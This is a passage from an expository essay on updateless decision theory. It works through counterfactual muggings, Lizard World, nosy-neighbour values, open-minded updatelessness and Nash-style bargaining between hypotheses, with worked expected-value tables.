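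Demski objected that an agent has no reason to adopt odds that only Omega believed. Suppose Omega asks for $10 and would have paid $1 million if some claim had been true. If the agent always gave the claim a probability of one in a billion, a policy of paying gains a tenth of a cent on average and costs almost $10. Demski then wondered whether an agent might still make a deal with the altered copy of itself that Omega imagines. The commenter instead no longer favored paying in a case where Omega would have rewarded him if the second prime number were 4. He added that an Omega that searches for complicated falsehoods could take money from anyone who relied on being unsure about them.

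Another answer is to judge the policy from what the agent believed before it calculated the digit. Demski developed this idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), using a logical inductor, a procedure that gives probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it calculates. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the resulting probabilities to pick a policy. The policy can use what the inductor works out later. If the digit is too hard to calculate in that brief run, the agent pays.

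Demski called the method "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how short the first run should be. A shorter run lets the agent pay when the digit is easier to calculate, but it also makes the agent take wilder possibilities seriously. He gave the example of a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime, and asked how much the agent should know about prime numbers when it chooses. Suppose Omega picks a 100-digit number at random. It asks the agent for $1,000 if the number isn't prime, and if the number is prime, it gives the agent $100,000 provided the agent would have paid when asked.

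| What the agent knows when it picks its policy | Probability of prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about primes | 50% | $49,500 |
| How rare primes of this length are | 0.43% | about -$560 |
| That, and that no prime below 100 divides the number | 3.6% | about $2,600 |
| The result of a full test | 0 | -$1,000 |

The best policy changes with every step, and each row is a state the agent really passed through on its way to the answer.

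An agent in an early state may also be unable to tell how hard the problem is. In one commenter's model, Omega rewards an agent if Omega can prove "if the digit is odd, the agent pays". If Omega could prove that the digit is even, it could trivially prove this statement about any agent, so even those that refuse to pay would get the prize. An agent too weak to calculate the digit is also too weak to prove that Omega can't, so it can't be certain that refusing would lose it the prize. Demski replied that the agent could become confident from experience that a digit is hard to calculate, without having a proof.

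The remaining answer is to update on mathematics in every case, even if one is updateless about coins. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gave the best argument for this. When an updateless agent sees how a coin landed, it learns which possible world it is in, but it still considers the other possible worlds when choosing what to do. When it calculates a digit of pi, it learns which worlds were possible in the first place. No one exists in an impossible world to benefit from the payment, so the agent shouldn't pay.

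This avoids having to describe an impossible branch, but it makes computing power a liability. An agent that expects to calculate the digit before Omega asks for the money will refuse to pay if the digit is odd, so under Nesov's rules it will not get the million if the digit is even. While it is still uncertain about the digit, the agent would pay up to $499,500 to have its calculator break down. It would also write a successor that ignores the rule.

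The rule's answer also depends on how Omega chose the digit. Suppose Omega rolled dice to decide which position in pi to look at. Other rolls would have led to digits of the opposite parity, so an agent that knows every digit of pi can still treat the roll as an ordinary coin toss, and it pays. If Omega was always going to use the millionth digit, the same agent refuses, even though the request and the digit are the same.

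## When the prior is mistaken

An agent that follows UDT keeps ranking its policies by the same prior, whatever it learns. This does no harm in a puzzle, because the puzzle's author supplies the right probabilities. Outside puzzles, an agent starts with partly wrong beliefs and has to learn from experience what kind of situation it is in. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that a fixed prior can keep the agent from acting on what it learns.

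### The same toss every week

Demski begins with a longer version of the mugging. Omega reports tails and you pay it $100. A week later it asks for another $100 and explains that it is still using last week's toss. It will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated you and given you $10,000 for each week in which the simulation paid.

Every week's deal is worth $4,950 when judged from the prior, so an agent that follows UDT never stops paying. Over fifty years it pays 2,600 × $100 = $260,000, and on heads it would have received $26 million. Demski assumes that you can afford this, that utility is proportional to money, and that later payments count for less, so that the total stays finite. He suspects that many readers who pay gladly at first will feel foolish by the hundredth week. He asks any who don't to imagine that Omega uses the same digit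 of pi each time.

Some commenters saw nothing new in this. One said that Omega might as well come once and ask for a recurring payment. Another asked why Demski didn't just raise the stakes, since the agent learns nothing relevant from one week to the next. They seem to be right, because an agent that has heard "tails" knows as much about the toss in the first week as in the hundredth. If the hundredth payment is a mistake, the first one was too. A growing reluctance to pay may only show that losing $260,000 hurts more than 2,600 times as much as losing $100. Demski later granted that the example works only on people who already share his intuition, and said his other example was more motivating.

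### Lizard World

Suppose your prior allows for two places where you might find yourself, Earth and Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is to act that way elsewhere. Let L be the prior probability of Lizard World, and R the reward there for a policy of refusing muggings on Earth. If you would face one mugging on Earth, your two policies are worth

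- paying on Earth: (1 - L) × $4,950
- refusing on Earth: L × R.

UDT therefore refuses on Earth when

L × R > (1 - L) × $4,950,

which means that L must exceed $4,950 / (R + $4,950).

| Reward in Lizard World | L above which UDT refuses on Earth |
|---|---|
| $4,950 | 1 in 2 |
| $1 million | about 1 in 200 |
| $1 billion | about 1 in 200,000 |

The lizards have the same effect as No-mega, but here the agent may have a lifetime of evidence that it lives on Earth. Suppose L is 1/2, R is $1 billion, and everything you have seen is a trillion times more likely on Earth than in Lizard World. After updating, you give Lizard World a probability of about one in a trillion, so the lizards' reward adds only a tenth of a cent to the expected value of refusing. A UDT agent has the same beliefs about where it is, but it ranks its policies by the prior, so it still multiplies $1 billion by 1/2 and refuses.

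A commenter doubted that this problem was special to UDT. An updateful agent might start out assigning a high probability to a God who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. Demski replied that updateful agents have more ways to correct such a mistake. Evidence can lower the probability of a strange hypothesis, and someone training the agent can correct its estimates of what acts are worth, but neither changes the prior weight of Lizard World. A prior that favours simple hypotheses may not help much, since lizards who reward updateful behaviour everywhere are simpler to describe than lizards who care about Earth in particular.

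The apple-hating God is a poor example for testing this reply, because a God who never intervenes leaves no evidence for an updateful agent to use. The two kinds of agent differ when a hypothesis predicts what they will see. If those predictions fail, an updateful agent can stop acting on the hypothesis, while an updateless agent may have to keep acting on it.

Another commenter pointed out that the lizards matter only if they outweigh their opposites. Let A be the prior probability of a world that pays R for accepting muggings on Earth. UDT then refuses when

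(L - A) × R > (1 - L - A) × $4,950.

If L and A are equal, the two worlds cancel out and the agent pays. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem, but he didn't expect everything to cancel out. With large rewards, L and A would have to be almost exactly equal to do so. If R is $1 billion, L is 1 percent and A is 0.999 percent, the left side is $10,000 and the right side is about $4,851, so the agent still refuses.

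UDT therefore pays in counterfactual mugging only if nothing else in the agent's prior outweighs Omega's offer. Demski thinks this is a lot to assume. An agent that has to learn which world it is in needs a broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, which gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate. A prior that broad will include many worlds as odd as the lizards'.

### Two conditions for learning

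Demski states two conditions an agent might meet in order to learn. Let P0 be the agent's original prior, and Pn be that prior updated on the agent's first n observations.

Under Learning-UDT, for every n there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pn. Since this includes P0, the agent's decisions must eventually be optimal under both the original prior and each updated version. In the weekly mugging this never happens, because paying is always optimal under P0 and refusing is optimal under every version that takes account of "tails". An agent can meet the condition only if its prior excludes worlds like these, where its acts in one branch go on affecting another branch forever.

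This keeps the fixed prior but gives up some of its breadth. In Demski's essay, an imagined critic objects that the condition requires agents to be deluded unless reality itself rules out such worlds. Demski concedes that it doesn't, but defends the restriction as a simplifying assumption, like the assumption in the study of learning that an agent's environment contains no deadly traps. It is also an open problem whether any prior can satisfy Learning-UDT and still be rich enough to learn about muggings.

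Eventual Learning keeps the broad prior but changes how the agent uses it. At time t, the agent ranks its policies by P_{f(t)}, where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit. The agent may be slow to take account of an observation, but it eventually does.

Suppose the delay is 52 weeks. In the weekly mugging, the agent pays 52 times and stops in week 53, when the result of the toss enters the probabilities it uses. It loses $5,200 on tails and would have gained $520,000 on heads, so before the toss its policy is worth

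0.5 × $520,000 - 0.5 × $5,200 = $257,400.

If Omega instead tosses a new coin every week, the agent pays whenever it hears "tails", because the latest result is always too recent for the agent to use. The lizards also lose their influence once year-old evidence has made Lizard World improbable enough.

This gives up dynamic consistency. In week 1 the agent wants its later self to keep paying in week 53, and would bind it to do so if it could. The length of the delay is arbitrary, and the definition allows a delay of zero, which is ordinary updating. Demski wants the agent to update more slowly than that, so that it learns to pay when Omega keeps tossing new coins. He uses Eventual Learning mainly to show what UDT lacks, and doesn't propose it as a rule that every rational agent must obey.

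A commenter argued that no condition can avoid the choice between updating, which gives up the strategic gains of a fixed policy, and not updating, which means the agent can never escape a bad prior. Demski answered that an agent can accept Omega's offer some of the time and so get part of the gain while limiting its losses. The commenter replied that the agent still has to choose one or the other in any single decision. The example supports both points. Over fifty years, never refusing is worth 2,600 × $4,950 = $12.87 million as judged before the toss, and the agent with the one-year delay gets a fiftieth of that.

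### Nosy neighbours

An agent with a fixed prior can still respond to evidence. One commenter imagined two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000. A long calculation shows which is which. Opening one at random is worth 0.5 × $100 - 0.5 × $10,000 = -$4,950, so an agent that follows UDT leaves both closed if it has no time to calculate. If it has time, its best policy is to calculate and then open the envelope containing $100.

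Demski replied with an example in which the agent is unsure what it should value. People build a very powerful machine to serve their values. They know that they value either puppies or rainbows, and they consider each equally likely. The machine can tell which within seconds of starting. If people value rainbows, filling the universe with them is worth 100. If they value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make.

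The best policy depends on whether each set of values applies in the world where the other set is correct. Demski calls hypotheses "nosy neighbors" when their values apply in each other's worlds, a name he credits to a writer known as Diffractor.

| Policy | Each hypothesis cares only about its own world | Each cares equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0.5 × 90 = 45 | 0.5 × (90 + 90) = 90 |
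| Always make rainbows | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |
| Make whichever people value | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever they don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, UDT recommends finding out what people value and making that. In the second, it recommends rainbows even if the machine has conclusive evidence that people value puppies.

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) points out that one world can contain information about another, for instance in a detailed simulation or in the truths of mathematics. Someone in the puppy world can therefore care about puppies in a world that doesn't exist. Someone who cares what happens in an abstract computation, whether or not anyone runs it, has nosy values. Beliefs can have the same effect if Omega creates or destroys puppies according to what it calculates would happen in the rainbow world.

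Suppose that, under each hypothesis, its favoured thing is worth k times as much in the other world as in its own. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100k), which exceeds the 95 from making whichever people value when k is greater than 0.9. If puppies were worth only 10, making whichever people value would be worth 55, and UDT would ignore the evidence once k exceeded 0.1. A fixed prior is therefore most likely to override what the agent learns when much more value is at stake under one hypothesis than under the other.

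One could avoid the problem by assigning zero probability to all nosy hypotheses, but Demski rejects this because human values may be nosy.

### Revising the prior without updating on everything

Demski's critic says that UDT departs from what is best in the agent's own branch only for a good reason. Demski answers that a reason supplied by the prior is good only if the prior is good. The critic replies that the agent has nothing better to use, because an agent judging by its own probabilities will rate them best. Demski points out that this holds only when the agent compares them with alternatives it can write down in full. For example, Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. The critic says that a fixed prior can handle this case too, if Alice's policy is to follow Bob's beliefs once she learns them. But Alice would then have to plan for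 every set of beliefs Bob might have, which may take more computing power than she has.

Open-minded updatelessness tries to improve an agent's prior without updating on every observation. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) proposed it in *Open-minded updatelessness* for agents that have failed to think of some possibilities. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior to the one it should have had from the start if it had known of that possibility. Among the policies that fit what it has already done, it then follows the one that is best by the revised prior, whereas a closed-minded agent sticks to its old plan.

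They illustrate this with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first. The predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice would drive straight on regardless, and drives on if it foresees that she would give way. Alice gets 0 if she drives on and the predictor swerves, -1 if she gives way, and -10 if they crash. She plans to drive on whatever happens, expecting the predictor to swerve.

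The predictor drives on anyway, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some predictors are "crazy" and drive on no matter what they foresee. Let c be the prior probability she now thinks she should have given to the predictor being crazy. Driving on has an expected value of -10c and giving way has a value of -1, so she should give way if c is above 10 percent.

| Alice's way of choosing | c is 5 percent | c is 50 percent |
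|---|---|---|
| Updateful | Gives way | Gives way |
| Closed-minded | Drives on | Drives on |
| Open-minded | Drives on | Gives way |

The left-hand column shows that open-mindedness differs from updating. An updateful Alice who sees a car coming straight at her gives way whatever the prior was, but an open-minded Alice with c at 5 percent drives on and crashes, because a policy of driving on would have made most predictors swerve.

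But other agents can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If a normal predictor foresees that she will come to think c should have been 50 percent, it can drive on just to make her aware of crazy predictors, and she will give way. Kokotajlo argued in the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness* that commitment races would therefore continue, since agents could make outlandish threats to get others to become aware of them, revise their priors and give in. A defender of the proposal replied that Alice would have wanted to give way anyway if she had known of crazy predictors from the beginning, so the trick leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have.

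This defends Alice's choice, but it doesn't answer Kokotajlo's point about races. Macé and colleagues also describe a version in which Alice keeps to her old plan whenever revising it would let others exploit her. No predictor can then gain from the trick, but she crashes whenever she meets a crazy predictor. Macé and colleagues prefer the version that others can exploit.

Alice's decision also depends on how she sets c, and there is no agreed rule for setting it. Some philosophers recommend keeping the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities, so that if one was twice as likely as another, it remains so. This rule doesn't determine how probable the new possibility should be, and critics object that a new possibility can also change how the old ones compare. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, finds that arguments which all support the same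 rule for responding to evidence support several different rules for growing awareness, some apparently too weak and others too strong. Alice could then reasonably set c at 5 percent or at 50 percent, and those two values lead her to opposite acts.

Alice's original prior might limit her new one. Many philosophers think standard Bayesian theory can't handle growing awareness, because it would need a catch-all claim such as "something I haven't thought of is true", which they consider defective. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that this objection fails. If Alice gave such a catch-all a probability of 4 percent before the game, crazy predictors can take up at most 4 percent, so she should drive on. But the more her old prior fixes the new one, the less she can correct a prior that was badly wrong.

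An agent can also revise its prior because it has changed its mind about how to set priors, and Demski puts most weight on this reason. He imagines people who want a machine to use their prior but can only narrow it down to two candidates, while the machine can tell which is correct. If the machine used a fixed half-and-half mixture, the result could be catastrophic according to the correct candidate, so they would want it to update on which one is correct. Demski thinks people are in a similar position themselves, because they are still working out which beliefs they would endorse on reflection.

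Such an agent still pays in Nesov's mugging, because hearing "tails" neither reveals a new possibility nor gives it a reason to think that even odds were the wrong prior. Lizard World is harder because learning that you are on Earth is ordinary evidence, which an open-minded agent is not allowed to use to revise L. To lower L, it has to conclude that L was always too high, perhaps because the lizards seem arbitrary. An agent may find it hard to separate that reason from the fact that it sees no lizards. Kokotajlo had a related doubt about whether anyone can cleanly remove their evidence and recover their prior.

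Open-mindedness is therefore a distinct position when an agent revises its prior because of a new possibility, as in Chicken. When the agent revises its prior because of reflection, the position is only as clear as the agent's standards for a good prior. Demski suggests one such standard, which is to regard a toss as fair if it fits naturally into a series of tosses that come up heads about half the time and have no other pattern he could exploit. This standard supports even odds for Omega's coin, but there is no obvious series of worlds from which to estimate how often an agent finds itself among lizards.

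### Bargaining between branches

Demski's essay also considers a different approach, suggested by Diffractor and the researcher Scott Garrabrant. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and imagines them bargaining over its policy, so that no hypothesis loses everything just because another has more at stake.

Nesov's mugging seems a poor case for a bargain, because the version of you that sees tails pays $100 and the version that sees heads has nothing to offer in return. Demski supposes the payment might be part of some larger agreement, and gives a toy example in which you have $500 and Omega will ask for $100 five times, always using the same toss. The two versions of you settle on the number of payments that maximises the product of what they end up with, which is the Nash solution if each would have nothing without a deal.

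| Number of payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, which fits the intuition that paying Omega once is reasonable and paying forever isn't. But the result depends on what each branch gets if they fail to agree. If each would keep its $500, the tails branch loses money with every payment and has no reason to accept any. An ordinary updateless agent with even odds would also pay exactly twice, without any bargaining, if its utility rose with the logarithm of its wealth, because maximising the average of two logarithms is the same as maximising the product.

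*Geometric UDT* turned this sketch into a definite rule in November 2025. Without a deal, the agent would follow the policy that an updateful theory recommends. It departs from that policy only to maximise the product of the hypotheses' gains:

product over H of [ EU(policy given H) - EU(updateful policy given H) ].

In the nosy neighbours case, the updateful policy gives people whatever they value, which is worth 90 if they value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows. Making more rainbows in the puppy world raises the value under one hypothesis only by lowering it under the other, so no trade improves on that policy, and the machine acts on what it learns. A trade would improve on it if each world were better suited to making what is valued in the other, as in Dai's story of the paperclip and staple maximisers.

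A commenter on *Geometric UDT* objected that if both sets of values are nosy, always making rainbows is correct because rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that this would be a catastrophe if people value puppies, while his rule never does worse than the updateful policy by their true values, whichever those are. His rule guarantees 90 or 100, which averages 95, while always making rainbows yields 0 or 200, which averages 100. Someone who trusts the even odds and cares only about the average has no reason to give up those 5 points.

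Demski acknowledges that the rule has faults. If two hypotheses are exact opposites, any policy that gains under one loses under the other. The best outcome for the pair is no gain under either, which makes the whole product zero, so the rule doesn't favour a policy that would do better under every other hypothesis. In a very broad prior, every hypothesis may have an exact opposite, and then no policy does better under all of them. Demski suggests counting only a coalition of hypotheses that almost certainly includes the right one. A commenter also noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the rule could select a policy that does worse under both hypotheses. Excluding policies that do worse under any hypothesis prevents this.

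Lizard World causes a further difficulty if it and Earth count as separate hypotheses. The updateful policy, where the agent starts, already refuses muggings on Earth, which is exactly what the lizards want. Any move towards paying would make the agent worse off in Lizard World, and no concession on Earth could make up for that. The agent therefore refuses however small L is, whereas UDT refuses only if L is large enough. The rule does better against lizards who reward a costly ritual that an updateful agent would never perform, because a reward in Lizard World alone can't justify a loss on Earth.

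In *Coherent Care*, a later essay, Demski argues that UDT performs best across a wide class of decision problems but calls its need for a prior "a real cost of UDT". An agent can apply CDT or EDT using only its present state of mind, but UDT also requires a prior. He suggests that this state of mind could include a prior alongside the agent's current credences. The prior could then change when the agent's concepts change, which would be a form of open-minded updatelessness.

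Demski also applies the bargaining proposal to the original mugging. If an agent treats all possible worlds as one hypothesis, there is nobody to bargain with, so it follows ordinary UDT and pays. If it divides them finely enough, it acts like an updateful agent. In particular, it may treat the result of Omega's toss as part of its uncertainty about what it cares about. Heads and tails are then separate parties, the tails party has nothing to gain, and Demski allows that the agent may refuse to pay. He says he hasn't fully worked this out, and he gives no rule for deciding which facts should divide the parties.
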